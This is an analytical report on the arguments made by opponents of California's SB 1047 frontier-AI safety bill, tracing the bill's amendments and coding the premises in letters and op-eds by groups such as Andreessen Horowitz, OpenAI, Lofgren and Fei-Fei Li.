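# What opponents of California's SB 1047 argued: the premises in their published letters, op-eds and submissions

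## What did SB 1047 require, and how did its text change?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required the companies that build them to test for catastrophic dangers, publish a plan for preventing them, and keep the ability to shut the models down. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it classified models by size and ignored where people used them. A successor, SB 53, became law in 2025.

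Other states had already passed AI laws. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mentions a Utah law that requires generative systems to disclose that they are synthetic and a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. SB 1047 instead dealt with how companies develop models, and with harms that no model had yet caused. Critics could therefore deny that the danger was real, or accept that it was and object to the bill's remedy. Much of the published opposition is hard to judge without knowing which draft of the bill the critic had read.

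### Which models and which harms

The bill sorted models by the computing used to train them. Training is the process by which a model learns from data. The bill's unit was the "integer or floating-point operation". A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step by a computer. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a covered model was one whose training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, as estimated by the developer at average cloud-computing prices.

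Under the bill, a computing cluster had to be capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at exactly that speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth as many operations.

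A company could also have come under the bill by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. If it fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, the result would have been a new covered model, with the company as its developer. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset both operation thresholds by regulation. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have been adjusted only for inflation.

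A copy of a covered model fine-tuned below the threshold was a "covered model derivative", as were unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. The definition seems to contain a drafting error, because read literally it includes a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars would not be a covered model, and its fine-tuning would not make it a derivative. People on both sides were worried about exactly these cheap alterations. The gap may have mattered less than it appears to, because the developer still had to describe how its tests dealt with modifications after training.

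A "critical harm" was one that a covered model or derivative caused or "materially enabled", of any of these kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious enough crime (one of intent, recklessness or gross negligence) if a person did it;
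- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. It also excluded harm done by a larger piece of software when the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to cause the harm.

### What developers had to do, and when

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers, and build the capability for a "full shutdown", which opponents called a kill switch. In the final text, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every covered model and derivative that the developer controlled. The developer also had to write a "safety and security protocol" that explained how it would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how those tests allowed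 for later modifications, and when it would shut the model down. It had to publish a redacted copy, and the Attorney General could ask for the full one.

Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards and make the model's actions traceable. The bill prohibited using or releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The developer made that judgment without needing official approval, but the state could challenge it in court.

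The duties on cybersecurity, incident reporting and shutdown covered derivatives of a model only if the developer controlled them. The duty to take care over safeguards and the ban on release had no such limit, so a developer had to consider what strangers might do with copies of its model.

Every year the developer had to review its protocol and safeguards, hire an independent auditor (from 2026) and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as a theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model and be able to cut them off. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and included plans for a public computing cluster,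 CalCompute, for researchers and startups.

The bill would have let the Attorney General sue for civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages and injunctions. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with rival developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, none of which would have been conclusive.

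### From February to August

Hardly any of these provisions had the same form in February as in the bill the governor received in September. The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists amendments on 20 March, 8 April and 16 April. *Bill Texts*, on the legislation-tracking site LegiScan, shows at least one more in May, then others on 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August, for a total of at least nine rounds. The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed its amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 to 9.

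The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill, which in California means that they formally backed it as outside groups. Its best-known supporters included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, and the AI company Anthropic, which gave measured support after the legislature adopted some of the changes it had asked for.

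The first column below follows the bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). "Models" later replaced "Systems" in the title.

| Provision | 7 February, as introduced | 18 June, committee amendments | August, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance or general capability; no dollar floor | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million; or fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations | Same, but fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million |
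| Exemption for models judged safe | "Positive safety determination" (from April, "limited duty exemption") | Abolished | None |
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance", with a note that this is not certainty | "Reasonable care" |
| Full shutdown | The model and all copies and derivatives in a person's custody, control or possession | Training; a covered model; derivatives the developer controls | Training; covered models and derivatives the developer controls |
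| Certification | To the Frontier Model Division; penalty of perjury for the safety determination | To the Division, under penalty of perjury | Signed statement to the Attorney General; no perjury clause |
| State oversight | New Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | Division under a five-member Board of Frontier Models | No Division; nine-member Board and the Government Operations Agency |
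| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Mandatory from 2028 | Mandatory every year from 2026 |
| Civil penalties | No condition of harm | No condition of harm | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk to public safety |
| Injunctions | Only in response to harm or imminent risk | Only in response to harm or imminent risk | No such condition |

The February draft required developers to consider, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". This was a finding that they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, meaning that it could be used to enable one of the listed harms. By 16 April the legislature had renamed the finding a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may", so developers no longer had to consider it. Accounts of the bill often conflate the two terms. The April text also put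 the annual certification under penalty of perjury, which the February text had applied only to the safety determination. The legislature added the $100 million floor between 16 April and 5 June.

A less noticed change was made in June. Until then, the bill barred developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The committee's version dropped that rule but kept the ban on use and release, so the bill no longer prohibited any training run outright.

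Later accounts treat the August amendments as a retreat. Kohler reports that some advocates saw them as a watered-down compromise, and the text supports that view on most points. The amendments removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" that following the protocol would keep the developer from producing a dangerous model with "reasonable care", which concerns the developer's conduct and can be met even if harm happens. Reasonable care was also a familiar standard, since state law already makes people answerable for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the spring text.

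The usual summary, that lawmakers narrowed pre-harm enforcement, holds for civil penalties but not for injunctions. The final text allows civil penalties only where a violation has caused death, injury or loss of property, or poses an imminent threat to public safety. The February text allowed preventive orders "only in response to harm or an imminent risk", while the final text lists injunctive relief with no condition attached. *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), written on the 19 August text by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause in the training of the most powerful models, also says that there would be no penalties before harm or imminent risk, but that a court could order a developer to fix an unreasonable risk before a critical harm occurred. Opponents who still objected to pre-harm enforcement in September could cite the injunction provision.

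### Objections that outlived their text, and some that did not

Legislators removed one provision that opponents had criticized, an exemption from the bill's ordinary duties. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the exemption a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that a developer had to know before training whether a model was dangerous but could only find out by training it. The Chamber overstated the problem when it concluded that the bill prevented companies from training frontier models altogether. The text in early June let a developer without the exemption train a model under the ordinary duties, as long as no unreasonable risk remained. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found the exemption confusing, and the committee had removed it by late June.

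The shutdown requirement took longer to settle. In June, the committee's staff told the open-source community that it could "rest easy", because developers need only shut down models they controlled. But the June definition listed "a covered model" without mentioning control, and a summary of the mid-2024 text by the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, gives the same unqualified wording. One could argue that the definition already excluded downloaded copies, since an unmodified copy counted as a derivative and only derivatives under the developer's control were in scope, but that reading isn't obvious. Only the later text applied the words "controlled by a developer" to the covered model itself, so critics could fairly call the requirement ambiguous in July but not in September.

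Some amendments made the bill stricter. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) observed in July that the ban on risky releases covered commercial and public use but did not mention private use, which left companies with in-house models unsure whether it applied to them. The final text extended the ban to any use, including private use, that was not exclusively for training, evaluation or legal compliance. It also required audits two years sooner than the June text.

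Every draft included the 10^26 threshold and gave the original developer some responsibility for what other people made from its model. Critics of either provision could have sent the same letter in February and in September.

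## Which texts opposed the bill, and how can their premises be coded?

Some opponents reused passages from their earlier letters. On 11 March 2024 the trade association Chamber of Progress (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "the California tech economy is one of a kind" and praised its engineers, universities and entrepreneurs. Almost the same passage appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a letter of 27 August asking for a veto, which the Chamber signed with seven other groups. Every known round of amendments to the bill took place between the two dates.

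Other texts also share wording. An earlier coalition of mostly free-market think tanks warned legislators of "severe unintended consequences" for innovation, California's economy and American leadership in AI. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* contains the text, and International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) lists the signers. On 6 August the National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2024), used the same sentence almost word for word. In late June the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published an open letter that predicted a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small business, as Fortune (2024) reported. The "Please Veto" letter to Newsom, published online as *Open Letter* with 228 signatories, repeated that prediction in September with a different ending.

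Letters that share a sentence are weak evidence that several groups reached the same view separately. Letters with shared wording therefore form one "text family" and count as one source for the argument they share. Anything a letter adds on its own still counts.

### The corpus

A text belongs to the corpus if a named person or organization issued it between the bill's introduction and the veto, and if it gives a reason for opposing the bill, at least as then drafted. The corpus excludes social-media posts, remarks to reporters and statements made after the veto, such as House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). It also excludes the comments that individual signers attached to the "Please Veto" letter, such as one signer's complaint about "doomsayers who have no evidence", which the other 227 did not sign.

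The version of the bill that a writer had read sometimes has to be inferred from the text. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from a group whose members include IBM and Meta, is undated. It cites a million downloads of Llama 3, which Meta released on 18 April, and criticizes a threshold of 10^26 operations "or similar performance" with no dollar floor, so it addresses the April text. The first coalition's signers objected to both the $100 million floor and the limited duty exemption, so their letter predates the committee's removal of the exemption in June.

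The startup incubator Y Combinator's letter is a harder case because the founders who signed it may have been objecting to a previous draft of the bill. Y Combinator issued the letter, signed by more than 140 founders, on 21 June, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), an edition of Politico's California newsletter. The company's head of public policy said it came together in under 48 hours. Legislators amended the bill that same week, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024).

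Texts from August are easier to match to a version of the bill, because the 3 July text stood until 19 August. That version was current when Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener and when Fei-Fei Li (2024) made the best-known academic case against the bill in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...*. It was also current when Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, sent Wiener her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Even then, some opponents described an older version. In an early-August article, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) wrote that SB 1047 required a "positive safety determination" before training, a term that legislators had dropped by mid-April.

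Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly speaker after the committee's August amendments. OpenAI (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the software industry's trade association, SIIA (*Request for Veto of SB 1047*, 2024), wrote within the next eleven days. The Chamber of Progress published *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* after the Assembly vote.

| Date in 2024 | Author | Addressee | Version of the bill |
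|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Chamber of Progress | Senate Judiciary Committee | As introduced |
| After 18 April | AI Alliance | Public | April |
| By June | Ten signers from think tanks and advocacy groups, published by R Street Institute | Wiener and the legislature | May or early June |
| 21 June | Y Combinator and founders | Chairs of the Assembly judiciary and privacy committees | June, before or after the amendments of the 20th |
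| Late June | a16z, quoted by Fortune | Public | Probably 20 June |
| 2 August | Andreessen Horowitz | Wiener | 3 July |
| 6 August | Li | Readers of Fortune | 3 July |
| 6 August | NVCA | Chair of Assembly Appropriations | 3 July |
| 7 August | Lofgren, for the House Science Committee Democrats | Wiener | 3 July |
| Early August | University of California researchers, quoted by CalChamber | Not known | 3 July |
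| 13 and 16 August | Representatives Ro Khanna and Nancy Pelosi, separately | Public | 3 July, with amendments pending on the 16th |
| 15 August | Eight House Democrats from California | Newsom | 3 July |
| 19 August | Lofgren and Eshoo | Speaker Robert Rivas | 19 August |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Wiener | 19 August |
| 22 August | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Newsom | 19 or 22 August |
| 27 August | Eight groups, published by R Street Institute | Newsom | 22 August |
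| Late August | Chamber of Progress | Public | As passed |
| 30 August | SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association | Newsom | As passed |
| September | "Please Veto" signatories, *Open Letter* | Newsom | As passed |

The largest gap in the corpus is the lack of a submission from Meta. The corpus has none from Google either, although the Carnegie Endowment (2024) named both companies, along with OpenAI, among the developers that mobilized against the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed the "Please Veto" letter as a professor at New York University, so his signature does not represent Meta. The AI Alliance statement is the closest text to a Meta submission.

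Anthropic's August letter does not meet the inclusion rule because it was lukewarm about the amended bill but did not oppose it. The Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* quotes Anthropic's judgment that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company said it was not certain.

A third gap, missing and incomplete texts, could skew the results. The blog post *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* reports that The Economist published an editorial against the bill that called belief in catastrophic harm "quasi-religious". The corpus does not include this editorial, which would probably have added a text that dismisses the risk. The opponents' index, Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, lists many more items, including a Caltech letter and pieces from the Cato Institute and the Business Software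 Alliance. The corpus has only extracts or quotations from the Y Combinator letter, the researchers' letter and several of the trade and company letters.

### Nine codes

No published study appears to have counted or classified the arguments in these texts. The closest is an appendix to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), which sorts prominent people and organizations into "Pro" and "Con" without recording their reasons. It also lists OpenAI as "Pro", although OpenAI headed its letter "OPPOSE". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* instead separates disagreement about regulation from misreadings of the bill. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is a philosophical analysis of the general debate, not of SB 1047.

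The coding is therefore this report's own. No second coder has checked it, and a careful reader could code some passages differently. Four of the codes concern the risk and five concern the bill.

| Code | Premise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk denial | Catastrophic harm from AI is fiction or has no basis | The Chamber of Progress on "science fiction fantasies" |
| Evidence objection | There is not yet enough evidence that catastrophic harm is likely | Lofgren on "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties |
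| Measurement objection | Nobody can yet test for or forecast the risk well enough to support legal duties | Lofgren on a safety science "still in its infancy" |
| Priority objection | Legislators should deal with present harms instead | Lofgren on misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes |
| Liability | The bill punishes developers unfairly, especially for what others do with their models | Y Combinator's warning about jail |
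| Open models | The bill would deter companies from releasing model weights | The AI Alliance on shutting down downloaded models |
| Thresholds | The compute and dollar limits pick out the wrong models | Andreessen Horowitz on "arbitrary and shifting" thresholds |
| Economic cost | The bill would damage innovation, research, startups or competitiveness | NVCA on harm to California's economy |
| Jurisdiction | A state should not make these rules | OpenAI's call for a federal framework |

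Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes the jail warning from Y Combinator's letter, and Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports OpenAI's federal argument. Each code records what an opponent claimed, whether or not the claim was true of the bill.

Denial of the risk and the evidence objection need the most care to tell apart. An opponent who points out that nobody has yet used a model to cause mass casualties is making an evidence objection, because the statement allows that someone might, while an opponent who claims that it cannot happen is denying the risk. The eight groups that wrote to Newsom on 27 August did both. They stressed the lack of real-world cases, then quoted a summary of academic research that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". The University of California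 researchers are harder to classify. In the passage that Context Fund quotes, they accuse the bill's authors of trying to solve "questionably real problems". This expresses doubt about the problem, so it counts as an evidence objection, though it could reasonably be read as a polite denial.

Evidence and measurement are easier to separate, because evidence is about how likely the harm is and measurement is about whether anyone can determine that before releasing a model. A person could be sure that dangerous models are coming and still think the available tests are too poor to put into a statute.

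The totals count only stated premises. A premise that the argument seems to need, or that the wording hints at, is marked as implied and left out. The "Please Veto" letter, for example, supports regulation that is "grounded in evidence" and denies that SB 1047 meets that standard. This may mean that there was no evidence of the danger, or that there was no evidence the bill would reduce it. Because the letter doesn't make clear which, the evidence objection is marked as implied.

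An opponent who doesn't dispute a claim hasn't necessarily conceded it. In their letter to Wiener, a16z's lawyers called protecting Californians "a laudable goal" and argued that federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction, but neither remark commits the firm to a view on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Courtesies like "we share your goal" appear in several letters and get no code. Similarly, extracts can show that a writer used a premise but not that the writer avoided one.

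Coding some arguments required judgment. The complaint that legislators should regulate the use of models rather than their development falls under liability, because it is about who should be held responsible for misuse. Complaints that the developer's legal duties are vague also fall under liability. The argument that existing law already covers the dangers fits none of the nine categories, so the counts exclude it.

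### Coding Fei-Fei Li's op-ed

Li is a Stanford computer scientist who created ImageNet, the image collection that helped start the current era of AI. Her op-ed has 38 sentences. The table groups neighboring sentences that make a single point.

| Sentences | What Li wrote, in paraphrase | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | AI is powerful, and policymakers want governance that limits harm | None |
| 4–5 | She cautions against SB 1047, a well-meaning bill with unintended consequences for the whole country | None; the consequences come later |
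| 6–7 | Good AI policy encourages innovation and sets appropriate limits | None |
| 8 | The bill will harm the AI ecosystem, especially the public sector, academia and "little tech" | Economic cost |
| 9 | It will penalize developers, stifle open source and hamstring research, and will not address "the very real issues it was authored to solve" | Liability, open models, economic cost |
| 10 | It will punish developers and stifle innovation | Liability, economic cost |
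| 11–12 | It makes the original developer liable for misuse, which no developer can fully predict | Liability |
| 13 | Developers will pull back and act defensively | Liability, economic cost |
| 14–17 | A mandatory kill switch will make people afraid to build on open models | Open models |
| 18 | The bill will cripple public-sector and academic research | Economic cost |
| 19–22 | Universities need open models and data, and a kill switch would hold back students | Open models |
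| 23 | The bill will be a death knell for academic AI, which needs more public investment | Economic cost |
| 24 | "Most alarmingly", it does not address potential harms such as bias and deepfakes | Priority objection |
| 25 | It sets an arbitrary threshold | Thresholds |
| 26 | It provides no safeguard and only restricts innovation | Economic cost |
| 27 | With more public funding, academic models would cross the threshold | Thresholds |
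| 28 | The AI ecosystem will be worse off | Economic cost |
| 29–30 | The country needs a "moonshot mentality" about AI education and research | None |
| 31 | The bill is "arbitrarily restrictive" and will chill AI in California and beyond | Economic cost; thresholds implied |
| 32–33 | She is not against governance, and legislation is critical | None |
| 34 | AI policy must empower open source and provide uniform rules | Open models; jurisdiction implied |
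| 35 | SB 1047 falls short of those standards | None; a conclusion |
| 36–38 | She offers to work with Wiener, since the country follows California | None |

Twenty-three of the 38 sentences carry at least one code. Li used the open-models premise in ten, economic cost in nine, liability in five and thresholds in two. The priority objection appears in only one sentence, though she presented it as her most serious complaint. She never explicitly made a jurisdiction argument. Her use of "uniform" hints at one, but her offer to help write a better California bill suggests otherwise. A stricter coder might not count damage to university research as an economic cost, which would remove sentences 18 and 23 but leave the list of premises she used unchanged.

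Li, one of the bill's most prominent critics, did not deny the risk or raise an evidence or measurement objection. Whether she accepted the risk depends on what she meant in sentence 9 by "the very real issues it was authored to solve." The bill was meant to prevent mass casualties and other critical harms, so the phrase should refer to those. On that reading, she agreed with the bill's sponsors about the danger and doubted only that their bill would reduce it. But that reading is hard to sustain, because in sentence 24 she wrote that the bill "does not address the potential harms of AI advancement" and gave bias and deepfakes as examples. She never mentioned weapons or cyberattacks, which the bill did address. Perhaps by "issues" she meant AI safety in a loose sense, or was being polite to Wiener.

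In a separate comment quoted by Context Fund, she wrote that the bill "will not solve what it is meant to". This repeats the charge of ineffectiveness but omits the words "very real", so it leaves the question open. The coding therefore records no denial and an uncertain concession. Neither side could fairly cite the op-ed as testimony about catastrophic risk.

### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, answered Li in an open letter. It has no date, but he quotes a line about AI facing fewer rules than sandwich shops, which he credits to Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) is dated 7 August, so Marcus probably wrote on that day or soon after.

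On liability, Marcus replied that the bill asked developers to consider a short list of extreme harms and take "reasonable safeguards", not to predict every use, and that companies had already promised much of this voluntarily at the White House and in Seoul. He was right that Li had left out the list, but he did not mention that the text of early August also asked for a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk. Four days before Li's op-ed, a16z's lawyers had complained that nobody knew what that phrase required.

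He also doubted that the kill switch applied to open models once they had left the developer's control. The July wording gave both of them some support on this question. He pointed out that a company able to spend $100 million on a training run is not "little tech". He was right about who would have had to comply, but this misses most of Li's argument. She conceded in sentence 27 that academic models fell below the threshold. She worried that larger companies would stop releasing the models that universities and startups depend on.

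Marcus then objected that Li claimed to favor governance but offered no way of dealing with mass casualties, weapons of mass destruction or autonomous crime. The coding supports this, since none of her 38 sentences mentions these dangers. He did not accuse her of thinking them imaginary, and he did not reply to her point about bias and deepfakes or her charge that the threshold was arbitrary. He closed by comparing AI with medicines, aircraft and cars, whose makers are commonly asked to evaluate safety against set standards, and wrote that Li had not really dealt with the comparison. The comparison is an argument for regulation in general, which Li had said she supported.

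## Who said that catastrophic risk from AI was unfounded?

Li's op-ed did not mention mass casualties. Other opponents did, and they either dismissed the risk, said nobody had shown it was likely, or said California had more pressing problems. Few of the formal letters dismissed it outright.

Many of those lines concerned human extinction or an AI takeover, but the bill's definition of critical harm mentioned neither. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, an article that favored the bill, Lovely (2024) reported that Wiener and leaders of two sponsoring groups told him they were far more concerned with catastrophes well short of extinction. An opponent could be right that extinction is far-fetched without having addressed the risk of a cyberattack on a power grid.

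### LeCun and Ng

The two best-known denials came from computer scientists, and neither was in a letter to legislators. In one, Yann LeCun wrote that policy makers "should not listen to fringe AI doomers". Context Fund reprints the line without a date, among comments that run to mid-August 2024. "Fringe" was a poor description of the bill's supporters, who included Bengio and Hinton, with whom LeCun shared the Turing Award.

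Hinton endorsed a letter in which more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, citing cyberattacks on infrastructure and easier access to biological weapons. LeCun replied on 11 September that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of AI's near-term capabilities, VentureBeat reported. He wrote that they were inexperienced, underestimated how hard the next steps in research would be, and wildly overestimated their employers' lead. This forecast about timing is more careful than the claim about doomers, because dangerous models could be further off than the enthusiasts believe without being fictional.

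Context Fund quotes Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group and the education company Coursera, recalling that "about 12 months ago" the Center for AI Safety had warned of human extinction, and that many people in AI had pointed out that this "dystopian science-fiction scenario had little basis in reality". The Center published its warning on 30 May 2023, so Ng was probably writing in the late spring of 2024. He already held this view in 2023, when he asked his audience to explain why anyone thought that AI might wipe out humanity, according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*.

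Ng made his fuller case before the bill was introduced, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), which described AI as a general-purpose technology with "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". He objected to a much-reported comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, writing that AI helps people make better decisions, while nuclear weapons blow up cities. He argued that the fear persisted because some large companies would rather not compete with open-source software, so they have a motive to spread alarm and win regulations that burden their rivals.

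The explanation that the largest developers were spreading alarm to obtain regulation fits SB 1047 badly, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. People can also exaggerate a danger that is real. Ng's remark about nuclear weapons is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a model is itself like a bomb, but SB 1047 was mostly about models that help somebody build a weapon or attack a network, and that includes helping them make better decisions.

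Ng did not base his case against the bill on denying that AI could be dangerous. In his newsletter, The Batch (2024), he argued on 5 June that regulators should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, a comparison that assumes people can put AI to destructive uses. He added that nobody had worked out how to make a model that people couldn't adapt to harmful ones, a point that supporters of the bill could also have made. Fine-tuning removes the safety training from open models, and "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around that training, defeat it in closed ones. In a later letter in The Batch's *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*, he wrote of "supposed risks", but his argument was about the difficulty of measuring them: even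 leading researchers weren't sure what harms a model might enable. A month after the veto, in the Halloween issue of The Batch (2024), he returned to takeover scenarios and called them "based less on science than science fiction".

In the documents reviewed, the Chamber of Progress and the eight groups that wrote to Newsom on 27 August came closest to calling catastrophic risk from AI unfounded. Like Ng's remarks, the groups' quotation about "no existential threat" does not cover smaller catastrophes, since a model could do $500 million of damage without coming close to threatening humanity.

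On 7 August, Bengio and colleagues responded to the charge of "science fiction scenarios", which they attributed to "some AI investors". They granted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but said the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing and thought some could emerge within years. They also argued that if the dangers were fiction, companies should not mind being held accountable for preventing them. But even a developer certain that the dangers were imaginary had a reason to object, because the bill would have required audits, a published protocol and an annual signed statement whether or not the dangers existed.

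Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher, said that it "almost seems like science fiction" to see such a bill, but his remark doesn't belong among claims that catastrophic risk was unfounded. He was talking about the bill, and in particular about duties that began before training. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, an August article opposing the bill, joins his remark to a call for a narrower bill on near-term harms, which Context Fund attributes to Ethan Fast, a co-founder of a biology startup. Joining the two makes Stanley look more dismissive of long-term risk than he was.

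### "Questionably real"

The University of California letter referred to "questionably real problems" and used a harsher phrase, "scientifically unfounded", for the bill's methods. Its 70 signatories were 43 California academics, 21 academics from elsewhere and six people from industry. The passage that Context Fund reprints gives no reason for doubting that the problems are real, so it is very weak evidence about the risk, even though 64 academics signed the letter.

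Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, similarly warned in a statement to a Senate forum on AI that "unsubstantiated fears" could draw attention away from "real and immediate challenges", naming cybersecurity threats and the protection of consumer data. SB 1047 covered four kinds of harm, including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, so part of the bill concerned a problem he considered current.

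Mozilla wrote comments with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organizations prominent in open AI development. In introducing them, it described the harms the bill targeted as critical and "as of now theoretical". This is about the mildest version of the complaint, and it was accurate in the summer of 2024.

### Lofgren's letter and its footnote

Lofgren made the most careful version of this claim in a letter of 7 August, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. She said she firmly supported governance against "demonstrable risks to public safety", but that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models.

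Her argument was roughly that laws should address demonstrated dangers. Researchers had documented discrimination by AI systems, but nobody had documented a mass-casualty event or anything close to one. In her view, the bill would impose immediate costs on developers and everyone who builds on their models, to protect against a harm that might never come. She thought legislators could watch for evidence and act if it appeared. To support waiting, she cited the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which had recommended in July that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being.

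For the lack of evidence she cited one paper. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, examined the "marginal risk" of open models, meaning the danger they add beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already make possible. They set out six steps that a full analysis of a misuse risk should include:

1. identify the threat and who would carry it out;
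2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defenses that exist without them;
4. give evidence of the added risk;
5. consider how easily people could defend against it;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and judged six incomplete, including one on whether open language models would spread access to pandemic pathogens.

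Some of this supports Lofgren. In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues mention two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not give people significantly more access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet did. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. A reader of the paper in August 2024 would have learned that nobody had shown that chatbots help people make biological weapons.

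But the paper does not support everything Lofgren used it for. Kapoor and colleagues wrote about the added risk from publishing weights, whereas her sentence was about "advanced models" in general and the bill covered both open and closed ones. They called the research "insufficient" to characterize the risk, but warned that an incomplete study is not necessarily a flawed one. They said their framework did not account for risks nobody has thought of yet, and they left AI takeover out of the paper. Their one worked estimate on cyberattacks, that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, rested on the stated assumption that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved. So the paper supports the claim that nobody has shown the risk yet. It offers little support for the stronger impression a reader might take from her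 letter, that researchers had looked and found the danger small.

The bill already contained a version of the paper's main idea, though only for information. Its exclusion for information that people could get elsewhere was in effect a marginal-risk test.

Lofgren also wrote in her letter that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that standardized evaluations for critical harm did not yet exist. If so, the lack of evidence from evaluations is weak grounds for judging the risk either way, because nobody had the tools to find any. Her complaints about missing evidence and immature evaluations could each be sound separately, but together they weaken each other.

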